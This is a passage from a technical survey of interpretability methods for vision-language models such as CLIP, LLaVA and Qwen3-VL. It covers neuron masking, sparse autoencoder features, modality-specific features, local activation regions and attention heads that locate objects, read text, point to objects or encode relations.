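where $a_{u,i}$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on example $i$ and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss. They then masked the neurons from the top of the ranking until the output collapsed. Collapse meant a CLIP score of 22 or less, about the level of a random image and text, and a tenfold jump in perplexity, a measure that rises as the model assigns lower probability to the text.

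In LLaVA-1.5-7B, masking the same five neurons was enough to disrupt the model for every category: three in layer 1 and two in layer 30, counting from zero. For pictures of dogs, masking them raised perplexity from 2.2 to about 8,800. Masking five random neurons had a negligible effect. The abstract's lower figure of four refers to coordinates of an MLP block's output vector, each of which sums contributions from all 11,008 neurons in the block.

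By contrast, Lu and colleagues had to mask 61% to 97% of the units in LLaVA's connector, or 17% to about 30% of those in its vision encoder, to bring the CLIP score below 22. Even then, perplexity rose at most about fivefold, and the model still wrote fluent text, though it no longer matched the picture. They conclude that the language model is the main structural weak point.

Masking the five neurons also made LLaVA fail on prompts without any image, so they shouldn't be read as the place where the model understands images. For LLaVA, Lu and colleagues set $\alpha=0$, so the ranking uses only the size of the activations and will favour neurons that are extremely active on every input. Later layers have probably come to depend on those large values, which would make such neurons necessary for every answer even though they don't explain what any answer says.

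InstructBLIP, which is also built on Vicuna-7B, collapsed only after Lu and colleagues masked between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the category. They describe it as more robust, but they ranked its neurons with $\alpha=1$, which brings in the gradient, so the two models differed in how their neurons were ranked as well as in design. If a few critical neurons were far down InstructBLIP's list, the procedure would have had to mask thousands of others before reaching them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds a set of neurons sufficient for collapse, but not necessarily the smallest one.

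### Editing a neuron and tracing its inputs

Neurons are practical to work with because anyone with access to the weights can find the same neuron again and change it. Each neuron has a layer, an index and a fixed output vector, and needs no additional trained tool. Schwettmann and colleagues removed concepts from GPT-J's captions by altering neurons. Dang and colleagues describe text-only work that changed individual facts in GPT by locating and editing MLP neurons. An edit usually has to cover a group of neurons, and it also affects whatever else those neurons respond to.

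We can learn much less from a neuron about where its input came from, because the vector entering its block mixes the outputs of everything before it. If a neuron for "cat" fires at the last token of a question to LLaVA, its value can be the same whether the information about the cat came from the photograph or from the word "cat" in the prompt.

Second-order effects trace only the path onward from a neuron, and only part of that path. Gandelsman and colleagues treated the attention weights as fixed, so their formula leaves out how a neuron changes where later heads attend. They also did not study how neurons affect one another. Schwettmann and colleagues say that they did not investigate how earlier representations combine into the concept a neuron encodes.

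## Features learned from activations

Polysemantic neurons, such as CLIP's neuron 2914, respond to several concepts, so many researchers now study *features* instead. A feature is a direction in activation space that represents a concept, and it usually involves many neurons.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and allowing the directions to overlap. Suppose an activation vector has only two coordinates, but the model needs to represent cats, boats and cars. It can space three directions evenly around a circle:

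$$\text{cat}=(1,\,0),\qquad \text{boat}=(-0.5,\;0.87),\qquad \text{car}=(-0.5,\,-0.87).$$

We read off a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with the concept's direction and counting negative results as zero. A picture with only a cat gives the vector (1, 0). The three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the cat is detected, which is correct. If the picture contains a cat and a boat, the vector is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for cat and boat are both 0.5, so the right concepts are identified at half their strength. If all three concepts are present, their directions cancel out and the vector is zero. The scheme therefore works only if few concepts occur together. This is plausible for photographs, which show only a few of the thousands of things a model can recognise.

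In this example, the first coordinate responds to all three concepts, and the second is positive for boats and negative for cars. Someone who studied each coordinate separately would find two polysemantic units, even though each concept has its own direction.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to recover such directions from activations, without any labels. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, describe the standard form. An encoder converts an activation vector $v$ into a list of feature activations $\phi(v)$, usually much longer than $v$, and a decoder uses that list to rebuild the vector:

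$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=b+\sum_k \phi_k(v)\,w_k.$$

Here $w_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $b$ is a constant vector, and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(v)=\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\|\phi(v)\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second adds up the feature activations, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

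The second term is necessary because many lists of activations can rebuild the same vector. In the toy example, activations of 1, 0 and 0 for cat, boat and car give the cat vector exactly. So do 2, 1 and 1, because the three directions add to zero. Neither list has any reconstruction error, but their sparsity terms are 1 and 4, so training favours the first. Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the $K$ largest activations. Matryoshka SAEs also train smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the vector by themselves.

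The SAE doesn't name the directions it finds, so a researcher still has to label each feature, with the same risk of error as in labeling a neuron.

### Scoring features and neurons in CLIP

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP ViT-L/14-336, the vision encoder in LLaVA-1.5, and devised a score for how closely a unit keeps to one concept. They used a separate image model, DINOv2, to measure the similarity $s_{nm}$ of every pair of images. They then averaged these similarities, giving more weight to pairs in which both images activate the unit strongly:

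$$\text{MS}^k=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n^k\,\tilde a_m^k\,s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m}\tilde a_n^k\,\tilde a_m^k},$$

where $\tilde a_n^k$ is the activation of unit $k$ on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose a feature has activations of 1 and 0.8 on two koala photographs, 0.1 on a picture of a ruler, and 0 on everything else. If the koalas have a similarity of 0.9 and the other two pairs 0.05, the score is 0.729/0.98, or 0.74. The formula printed in the paper divides by the total number of image pairs instead. That would give almost zero for any feature that responds to few images, whereas the reported scores reach 1.00, so the weighted average is probably what Pach and colleagues computed.

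They checked the score against human judgment by showing people the top 16 images for each of two units and asking which set looked more focused on one thing. The majority of people agreed with the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. Agreement was 55.7% when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1 and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

Sparsity helps even without a larger dictionary. The best original neuron in each layer tested scored 0.01. With an SAE that had no more features than the layer had neurons, the best feature scored between 0.57 and 0.86, depending on the layer and the type of SAE. In CLIP's final layer, about 90% of the features in an SAE of this size scored higher than the original neurons.

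This comparison is less decisive than it looks. The "neurons" are coordinates of the vectors that CLIP passes between layers or outputs at the end, so the result doesn't directly cover the MLP neurons discussed above. The score also penalizes units that, like these coordinates, have some value for every image. After rescaling, even an ordinary image may get a weight near 0.5, so the score averages over almost all pairs of images. A coordinate could respond most strongly to koalas and still score close to zero. A feature for an abstract concept such as "three" would also score low, since pictures of three boats and three coins do not look alike.

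### Steering LLaVA through its vision encoder

Pach and colleagues then used features to change what LLaVA-1.5-7B writes. They trained an SAE on CLIP's patch vectors, with 64 times as many features as each vector has coordinates, and inserted it after the vision encoder. They set a chosen feature's activation to a fixed value at every patch, rebuilt the vectors, and passed them to the unchanged connector and language model.

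One feature responds to pencils. Given a blank white image and a request for a short love poem, LLaVA at first wrote about love and mentioned the colour white. As the researchers raised the feature's activation, the poem became about pencils. Setting the features for knives and laptops to negative values made LLaVA omit those objects from its descriptions, but it still mentioned the strawberries and the pencil holder beside them.

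In a broader test, they set each of 1,000 features to 100 in turn and asked LLaVA for one word describing the white image. They then used CLIP to compare this word with the images that most activate the feature. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. It is 0.283 for ImageNet pictures paired with their correct class names, and 0.185 for random pairs. Steering's effect is therefore not limited to the examples chosen for display. Steering shows that adding the pencil direction is enough to make LLaVA write about pencils, but not that LLaVA normally relies on this direction when processing an image of a pencil.

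### What depends on the dictionary

A neuron is part of the model, but a feature also depends on the SAE used to find it, so a different SAE might find different features. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this on SigLIP2, a model similar to CLIP, in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*. They trained five SAEs of 4,096 features each, which differed only in their random starting values, and matched the features of one SAE to those of another as closely as possible. The average similarity between matched features was only 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 features that accounted for about 99% of the total activation.

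Changing the training data had a similar effect. When Papadimitriou and colleagues varied the ratio of images to captions from 5:1 to 1:5, the SAE found different numbers of image and text features, but the most heavily used ones remained stable. The reply to the objection is therefore good for common concepts, such as "red" or "two women", but weak for rare ones. The unstable features included coherent ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, which are the kind someone searching a model for an unusual concept would be looking for.

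Dictionaries also have no natural size. In Pach and colleagues' experiments, monosemanticity improved overall until the SAE had four times as many features as the layer had coordinates, and then declined. The widest dictionaries had more high-scoring features, but these made up a smaller share of the total.

A second objection is that reconstruction loses information. In CLIP's final layer, Pach and colleagues' SAE explained 31.3% of the variance with one active feature per image, 66.8% with 20 and 74.9% with 50. They chose 20 as a compromise, which leaves about a third of the variance unexplained. That third may include information the model uses as well as noise. Researchers can limit this loss during an experiment by adding or removing one feature's direction in the original vector, so that the model doesn't run on the incomplete reconstruction. This doesn't help with concepts that are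 missing from the dictionary.

### One feature for image and text, or two?

In a multimodal model, a photograph of a surfboard and the word "surfboard" could activate the same feature or two different ones. To find out which, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained SAEs on images and captions together, using four models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2. They gave each feature $i$ a modality score, the share of its activation that comes from images:

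$$\text{Modality}_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[z_i]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{captions}}[z_i]},$$

with $z_i$ for the feature's activation. A shared feature would score about 0.5. In all four models, most features scored close to 0 or 1, and the pattern was even clearer when they gave heavily used features more weight.

How can these models match images with captions if the two activate different features? Papadimitriou and colleagues looked for pairs that work together, using the *bridge score*

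$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[z_i^{\text{image}}\,z_j^{\text{caption}}\big]\,(w_i\cdot w_j),$$

where the average runs over matching images and captions. The score is high only if image feature $i$ and text feature $j$ are often active together and also point in similar directions. This is a natural measure for CLIP, because CLIP compares an image and a text by a dot product. If we write both vectors as sums of features, that dot product splits into one term for every pair, and $B_{ij}$ is the average of that term. The pairs are rarely one to one. A visual feature for surfboards, for instance, is connected to a whole group of text features for related descriptions.

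The SAE itself may account for part of the split. Papadimitriou and colleagues found many features that are active almost only for images or only for text, even though their directions hardly distinguish the two. They attribute this to the step that enforces sparsity. Suppose a feature gets a value of 0.30 for both a picture and its caption, and the SAE keeps the 20 highest values for each. If the twentieth-highest value is 0.25 for the picture and 0.35 for the caption, the feature is active only for the picture, even though the model represents the concept equally in both cases.

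Yet Lee, Kwon and colleagues found evidence in *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) that the directions themselves differ. They trained separate SAEs on image and text vectors from CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2, then paired features that tend to activate on matching images and captions. Even the most strongly correlated pairs usually pointed in somewhat different directions. In CLIP, the two features for baseball had a cosine similarity of 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Training noise could explain some of the difference, since rare features also differ between two SAEs trained on the same data. But for common features, random starting values alone cause much smaller differences.

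Lee and colleagues also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that an SAE with enough features reconstructs best when it uses one feature for each direction. In the baseball example, a single direction halfway between the two would lose 21% of the squared length of each, so merging them reduces accuracy. Training an SAE only to reconstruct therefore favors splitting a concept in two.

Researchers can also force the features to be shared. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VL-SAE*, gave their SAE one encoder for both modalities and a separate decoder for each, so that the decoders can handle the differences between image and text vectors. The encoder activates feature $i$ according to the distance between the input $x$ and the feature's weights $u_i$, both scaled to length one:

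$$h_i(x)=2-\sqrt{2-2\cos(x,u_i)}.$$

By the triangle inequality, the activations for an image and its caption differ by at most the distance between their vectors. This limit is loose for CLIP, because Pach and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.283 between a picture and its class name, which allows a difference of up to 1.2 on a scale from 0 to 2. For LLaVA, Shen and colleagues tighten the limit by first training another network to bring matching images and texts closer together. They report that their shared features improve CLIP-style classification and reduce LLaVA's hallucinations. *SAVERA* (2026) also combines a shared encoder with separate decoders. These results show that a common set of concepts is useful, but they are poor evidence that the model itself uses shared features, because the researchers built the sharing into the tool.

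### Local regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a concept has the same direction wherever it appears. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) tested this on image encoders with kinds of pictures that look very different. It found that the linear structure is fragmented, although newer encoders have more consistent directions.

Kachko, Lapid and colleagues (2026), in *Through the LENS*, drop the assumption and divide activation space into local regions. They describe an activation $x$ in region $k$ as

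$$x=\mu_k+W_k z_k+\epsilon,$$

where $\mu_k$ is the centre of the region, $W_k$ contains ten directions in which activations vary within it, $z_k$ gives the position along them, and $\epsilon$ is noise. They fitted 8,192 regions to each of three layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, sampling image and text positions in similar numbers. A region counted as mixed if neither modality made up 80% or more of its activations.

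| Model | Layers | Mixed regions in the early layer | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 8, 16, 29 | 0 | 55 | 472 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9, 18, 27 | 464 | 61 | 128 |

Even the highest of these counts is below 6% of the regions, so separation by modality is not unique to SAEs. The early peak in Qwen3-VL fits its design, which adds visual information at several early layers, but two models are too few to establish the cause. A mixed region may also be less unified than its label suggests. One region in LLaVA has a label about space exploration and launches, but its text examples include a tennis player and a pop artist who each "launches" something, so on the text side it may partly represent the word "launch" rather than rockets.

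Kachko and colleagues then moved activations towards the centre of a region and had a language model rate the output from 0 to 2 for fluency and relevance to the concept. At layer 8 of LLaVA, moving the visual tokens towards image-dominated regions scored 1.31, and moving them towards text-dominated regions scored 1.24. A concept found mainly in text can therefore still influence the output through the visual tokens, even though this layer has no mixed regions.

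In the first of these conditions, steering with VL-SAE features scored only 0.23. People who rated 80 outputs also preferred LENS to VL-SAE, with median scores of 1.64 and 0.31, though simply naming the concept in the prompt scored 1.43. However, regions may not be better units. The centre of a region lies among activations that the model normally produces, whereas adding a large multiple of one direction can take an activation far outside its usual range. The methods also steered towards different sets of concepts.

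### Features and neurons as targets for intervention

If features separate concepts better than neurons do, changing a few of them should have a more specific effect. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the two in CLIP ViT-B/16. Like Pach and colleagues, they use "neuron" for a coordinate of the residual stream. They trained a linear map from these activations into CLIP's shared space, matching each activation vector to both the input picture and the label the model predicted. For each ImageNet class, they picked the five neurons or five SAE features that the map placed closest to the class name, then doubled their activations or set them to zero. They repeated the experiment with units chosen by other methods, including ranking by activation size and CLIP-Dissect, which matches a unit's activations across many images to concepts.

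The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a starting value of 61.1%.

| How they chose the units | Neurons doubled | Neurons removed | Features doubled | Features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation size | −8.1 | −23.3 | +0.4 | −15.9 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.0 | −1.2 | +4.9 | −11.1 |
| MICLIP | +1.1 | −1.5 | +5.9 | −17.7 |

With CLIP-Dissect and MICLIP, features had by far the larger effects, and in the expected directions. However, the interventions may differ in size. Five coordinates are a small part of a 768-coordinate vector, but five features may account for much of it because only a few are active at a time.

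The first row is an exception, because removing the neurons with the largest activations reduced accuracy more than removing any set of features. But doubling their activations also reduced accuracy, so these neurons are probably important to the model in general rather than to the class in question, like the five neurons that LLaVA cannot work without. Features were also not better in ResNet-50, a convolutional image classifier, where removing the neurons that MICLIP selected reduced accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 11.0 for features.

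### Features before and after multimodal training

Most MLLMs start from a pretrained language model, so many of their features may have nothing to do with vision. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the features that changed when the language model learned to use images. For each of LLaVA-MORE, PaliGemma 2 and InternVL3.5-2B, they took an SAE trained on the original language model and continued training it on the multimodal model's activations at text positions. Because the new dictionary starts as a copy of the old one, they could compare each feature with its earlier version by the cosine similarity of their directions.

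The selected features responded to visual questions and had similarity in the lowest quarter. They made up about 5% of all features in LLaVA-MORE, 20% in PaliGemma 2 and 13% in InternVL3.5. These percentages do not measure how much multimodal training changed the models, because the cut-off limits them to 25%.

To find features for spatial relations, Batra and colleagues kept those that were active more often on spatial questions and stayed active when they replaced the question with a neutral prompt. In LLaVA-MORE, this left 711 out of about a million. They then tested individual features by removing the component of every text-position vector $y$ that lies along the feature's direction,

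$$y\leftarrow y-(y\cdot w_k)\,w_k,$$

with $w_k$ scaled to length one. They did this in every layer, so that later layers could not put the component back. For the top spatial features, accuracy on the relevant relations fell by an average of 10.1 points in LLaVA-MORE, 12.3 in PaliGemma 2 and 14.6 in InternVL3.5. General question answering changed by at most 1.5 points. These are favourable cases, because the researchers ranked the features by the size of the drop and tested each on the examples that activated it most.

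Across 1,061 candidate safety features in PaliGemma 2, removing a single feature reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 9.7 points on average and left general accuracy almost unchanged. For a minority of the features, though, the model produced incoherent text instead of refusing.

The same experiments support a third objection to learned features, that a readable feature need not be causal. Batra and colleagues trained another SAE on LLaVA-MORE from scratch and picked the ten features most strongly associated with spatial questions. All ten were active on every test example, and removing them changed accuracy by only 0.2 points on average. The selection rule may explain this result as much as the SAE does, because without an earlier dictionary the researchers could select features only by how often they were active. When they used this criterion alone on PaliGemma 2's continued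 dictionary, removing the selected features reduced spatial accuracy by 15.1 points but general accuracy by 25.9, so those features were causal but not specific to spatial relations. Researchers can address the objection by testing every labelled feature by intervention and measuring the effect on unrelated tasks as well.

A feature's causal role can also change while its direction stays fixed. Removing PaliGemma 2's feature for "right side of" reduced accuracy on that relation by 30.6 points. Removing the same direction reduced accuracy by only 2.1 points in an earlier version of the model that could process images but had not yet learned to follow instructions.

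### Smaller or larger than a neuron?

A feature usually has a narrower meaning than a neuron, since it is meant to separate concepts that a neuron mixes, but it usually spans more of the model. Each feature in the toy example uses both coordinates, and a feature in CLIP's residual stream can use all 1,024. Its value may also include contributions from every earlier layer, whereas an MLP neuron belongs to one block.

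Researchers choose the size of an SAE's dictionary, so counting units doesn't settle the question either. Batra and colleagues' SAEs for LLaVA-MORE contain about a million features, roughly twice the number of MLP neurons in its language model. With a small enough dictionary, there would be fewer features than neurons, even though the model would be the same.

A layer contains its heads and neurons, but a feature is a direction to which many of them may contribute, so features do not fit between neurons and heads on a scale of size. A single neuron's output vector is also a direction and could be a feature. To find which parts of the model produce a feature, researchers need additional methods, such as attribution graphs built with transcoders, which are trained to imitate MLP blocks using sparse features.

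## Attention heads and MLP blocks

A neuron's activation can show that LLaVA represents a cat at some position in the sequence, but not how that information reaches the position where the answer appears. Only attention heads move information between positions, so researchers who want to trace an answer back to part of an image usually study whole attention heads and MLP blocks, called components.

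A head's computation has two parts. One part sets the attention weights. The head multiplies the vector at position $i$ by a weight matrix to get a query $q_i$, multiplies the vector at each available position $j$ by another matrix to get a key $k_j$, and compares them:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt d)},$$

where $d$ is the length of the queries and keys. The other part consists of the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$, which determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. Two heads can attend to the same patch and copy different things from it, such as its colour and its shape.

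An MLP block has no attention weights, and treating it as a unit means measuring the joint effect of all its neurons.

### CLIP's image vector as a sum

Before their work on second-order effects, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, used the residual stream to take CLIP's image vector apart. They studied three CLIP models with transformer image encoders: ViT-B-16, ViT-L-14 and ViT-H-14. Since the image vector is the class token's final vector multiplied by the projection matrix $P$, it is a sum over layers, heads and image positions, plus one term for each MLP block:

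$$f(I)=x_0^0P+\sum_{l,h,i}c_i^{l,h}+\sum_l m_0^lP,\qquad c_i^{l,h}=A_{0i}^{l,h}\,x_i^l\,W_V^{l,h}W_O^{l,h}P.$$

In ViT-L-14, with 24 layers, 16 heads per layer and 257 positions, this gives about 99,000 head terms for each image. Every term is a vector in CLIP's shared image-text space, so its dot product with a caption's vector measures how much it adds to the match between image and caption. Summing the terms over positions gives one head's contribution, and summing them over heads and layers gives one patch's contribution.

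To find out which terms matter, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages over the ImageNet validation images. CLIP's classification accuracy hardly fell:

| Model | Original accuracy | MLP contributions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| ViT-L-14 | 75.3% | 74.1% |
| ViT-H-14 | 78.0% | 76.3% |

CLIP may still need its MLP blocks, because the ablation changed only the final sum. Later heads still received the blocks' real outputs, and the second-order effects of neurons pass through those heads.

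The same test on the attention layers showed that nearly all the direct effect comes from the last four. Averaging the contributions of all earlier attention layers made little difference to accuracy, but it fell drastically when the last four were averaged too. In ViT-L-14, this leaves 64 heads to explain.

### Describing a head in words

Gandelsman and colleagues described each of these heads with an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts from the head's outputs for many images and a pool of 3,498 sentences, which they had ChatGPT write. It then repeats these steps:

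1. Take the dot product of every sentence's vector with every output, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image.
2. Remove that sentence's direction from all the outputs and from the remaining sentences.

The first step selects for variation because a sentence that matches every image equally well doesn't help identify what the head distinguishes. The second step prevents the list from filling up with near-synonyms. Suppose a head's outputs for four images, in two dimensions, are (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), and the pool contains "red" at (1, 0), "crimson" at (0.98, 0.2) and "triangle" at (0, 1). The variances are 9 for "red", 8.68 for "crimson" and 1 for "triangle", so the algorithm picks "red". Without the second step, it would pick "crimson" next. Removing the "red" direction reduces the variance for "crimson" to 0.04 but leaves "triangle" at 1,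 so the algorithm picks "triangle" second.

Many of the resulting lists have a clear theme. The top sentences for head 11 in layer 22 of ViT-L-14 mention charcoal grey, sepia and red. Those for head 1 in the same layer mention arches, triangles and ovals, and those for head 10 in layer 23 mention numbers of people and written numbers. Other heads have no obvious theme. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that these heads may have no coherent role, that the pool may lack sentences that describe their role, or that some may make sense only in combination with other heads. The pool may also be skewed towards certain themes, because the researchers asked ChatGPT for more sentences about patterns they had already noticed, such as colours.

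To test the descriptions, they replaced each head's output with its projection onto the 60 sentences chosen for that head, and replaced everything else in the sum with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the intact model. This is weak evidence for the descriptions, because a head in ViT-L-14 can write into only 64 dimensions, so almost any 60 directions would preserve most of its output. The sentences also preserved more accuracy than random directions or common English words at every list length tested, from 10 to 60, which is stronger evidence.

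As a separate check, Gandelsman and colleagues used the sum over patches to separate objects from background. They scored each patch by the dot product of its contribution with a given text's vector. This labelled 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best of the older heat-map methods they tested. They could also score patches for one head at a time. In one photograph, the patches showing the Eiffel Tower contributed most to a location head's direction for Paris.

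### Removing a misleading cue

If a head has a known role, a developer can remove it when that role causes mistakes. Gandelsman and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset that places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to rely on the background and misclassify water birds on land. They used the TextSpan lists to identify heads associated with locations, then replaced those heads' direct contributions with their averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and reported the best result. The table gives accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background.

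| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads (best of five trials) | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels were useful in all three models. In ViT-L-14, though, one random removal also gained 10 points, so only about 15 of the 25 points clearly depend on choosing location heads. ViT-H-14 still got most of the hardest group wrong.

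### Heads with particular jobs in generative models

Heads in an MLLM write into the language model's residual stream instead of a space made for comparing images with captions. Researchers have mostly looked for heads that matter for a particular task, using different kinds of evidence:

| Task | Models | Heads identified | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating objects | LLaVA-1.5-7B and nine others | 3 per model | Attention patterns |
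| Reading text in images | Qwen3-VL-8B and three others | Top 10% | Ablation |
| Pointing to objects in turn | Molmo-7B | A group in layer 19 | Patching of attention weights |
| Relations between objects | OpenFlamingo-4B, Qwen3-VL-4B | 10 per relation | Patching of head outputs |

### Locating objects

In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's attention reveals which object a phrase refers to. They took the attention weights from the last text token to all the image tokens for 1,000 image-phrase pairs. Averaging the weights over all heads gave a noisy map, so they used two criteria to search for individual heads.

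A head first had to put enough of its total attention on the image, at least 0.24 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Its attention also had to be compact. They marked every patch with above-average attention, grouped neighbouring marked patches into clusters $C_n$, and calculated the *spatial entropy*

$$H=-\sum_n p_n\log p_n,\qquad p_n=\frac{|C_n|}{\sum_m|C_m|}.$$

Twelve patches in one cluster have an entropy of 0, while 12 patches split into three clusters of four have an entropy of 1.10. For each pair, Kang and colleagues listed the ten heads with the lowest entropy among those that met the first criterion, then ranked heads by how often they appeared in these lists. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, head 24 in layer 14 ranked first, followed by head 13 in the same layer.

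Neither criterion uses the object's true location, but the maps of the highest-ranked heads also overlapped most with the correct objects. Kang and colleagues then added up the maps of the top three heads and drew a box around the brightest area. On the validation set of RefCOCO, a benchmark of phrases that refer to objects in photographs, 86.5% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's boxes were correct. The best earlier method without additional training had reached 65.0%, and Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes, had reached 87.0%.

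Both criteria were necessary. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, choosing heads by both gave 87.2%, compared with 23.9% using only total attention to the image and 31.3% using only entropy. Choosing new heads for each image gave 67.4%, probably because a head can have compact attention on the wrong thing in any one image.

This is good evidence that three heads' attention weights reveal where the object is, but it doesn't show that LLaVA needs those heads to answer questions about the object. The experiments that Kang and colleagues call ablations vary their own procedure, such as the number of maps they add up, and leave the model intact. "Only needs a few heads" therefore refers to drawing the box.

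### Reading text in images

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) removed attention heads in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They placed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them: Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B, Molmo2-7B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B. They scored each head by applying the logit lens to its output at the last position and averaging the probability of the correct word over 1,024 images. High-scoring heads were concentrated in late layers.

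They then replaced the outputs of the highest-scoring heads with averages, increasing the number of heads each time. By the time they had replaced the top 10%, none of the four models could still read the words. Replacing the same number of random late-layer heads did less damage, so the importance of late layers doesn't fully explain the result. But 10% is 115 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the experiment doesn't show what any single head does.

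Feucht and colleagues concluded that these heads turn image content into words generally, whether or not the image contains writing. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the two top-scoring heads attended to a cartoon's subtitle when the prompt asked for a transcription, to a mouse when it asked which animal was in the picture, and to a lifesaver when it asked about the lifesaver's colour. When the researchers forced the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing, the model output "feathers".

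To study what the heads copy, they added up the matrices of the top 10%, $L=\sum W_VW_O$. Multiplying a visual token's vector by $L$ gives roughly what these heads would write if they all attended to that token. The inverse also lets a researcher edit images inside the model. For a concept such as "tractor", they used an approximate inverse of $L$ to find the direction that the heads would turn into the word. They then changed every visual token's vector $x$ to

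$$x-\lambda v_{\text{old}}+\alpha\lambda v_{\text{new}},\qquad \lambda=\frac{x\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new concept. With "tractor" replaced by "revolver" and $\alpha=4$, Qwen3-VL-8B described a revolver modified to look like a classic car, complete with wheels and a driver. The directions that these heads read therefore influence descriptions of objects as well as transcriptions.

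It is less clear whether the heads are needed for tasks other than reading. When Feucht and colleagues removed them from Qwen3-VL-2B while it answered ordinary visual questions, its accuracy on questions with yes/no or numeric answers did not change. Its accuracy on other questions fell only slightly more than when they removed random heads.

An earlier paper, *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (Baek, Chang and colleagues, 2025), contrasted text-reading heads with retrieval heads, which copy words from earlier text into the output, and concluded from masking experiments that text-reading heads have a specialised role. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) found that the two sets of heads overlap in Qwen2-VL and Qwen3-VL. Training these models further on text recognition kept most of the same heads but changed how much each one mattered. The overlap suggests that reading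 relies partly on a general ability to find and copy information, which would also fit the heads' response to the bird's wing.

### Pointing to one object after another

When Molmo-7B is asked to count the boats in a picture, it writes the coordinates of each boat before giving the total, because its developers trained it to point. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether the model's attention also moves from object to object. The training does not require this, since it rewards only the written coordinates.

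Haputhanthri and colleagues calculated the centre of the model's attention on the image while it wrote each pair of coordinates. The centre was closest to the written point in layer 19. To test whether this attention had a causal effect, they took two points, A and B, from the model's answer, replaced the attention weights for A with those for B, and measured how much more likely the model became to write B's coordinates. The effect also peaked in layer 19, where repeating the test on individual heads identified a group they call *search heads*. They report that similar heads exist in Qwen2.5-VL and that removing them substantially reduces performance.

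This experiment patches the attention weights and leaves $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged, so it directly tests whether the location a head attends to matters. Suppose Molmo would normally point to six boats in order. If the researchers insert the attention for boat 5 when the model is about to point to boat 2, it goes on to boat 6 and never returns to boats 2, 3 and 4. If they insert the attention for boat 2 when it is about to point to boat 5, it then continues with boats 5 and 6 instead of starting again from boat 3. The model must therefore keep some record of how far it has got, in addition to where it is currently attending.

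Such a routine may help because objects with shared features interfere with each other. Haputhanthri and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to find objects such as a green T in pictures. Its attention went mainly to wrong objects that shared the target's colour or shape, and less to those that shared neither. Attending to one object at a time should reduce this confusion, and they found that training models to point eliminated such errors in their tasks.

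### Relations between objects

A head can also carry information about a task. In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) gave OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B four example images, each with the name of one object as the question and the name of another as the answer. In all four examples, the second object had the same relation to the first, such as being above it. The researchers then used a fifth image to test whether the model had picked up the relation.

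For each head, they averaged the output at the last token over many such prompts. They then ran prompts in which the examples showed four different relations and so gave no clue, inserted the average for one head, and measured the rise in the probability of the correct answer. Only a few heads, mostly in intermediate layers, had a consistently large effect. Fu and colleagues added up the averages for the top ten to get the relation's *function vector*,

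$$v_t=\sum_{(l,h)\in\mathcal A_t}\bar a_t^{\,l,h},$$

where $\mathcal A_t$ is the set of ten heads for relation $t$ and $\bar a_t^{\,l,h}$ is a head's average output.

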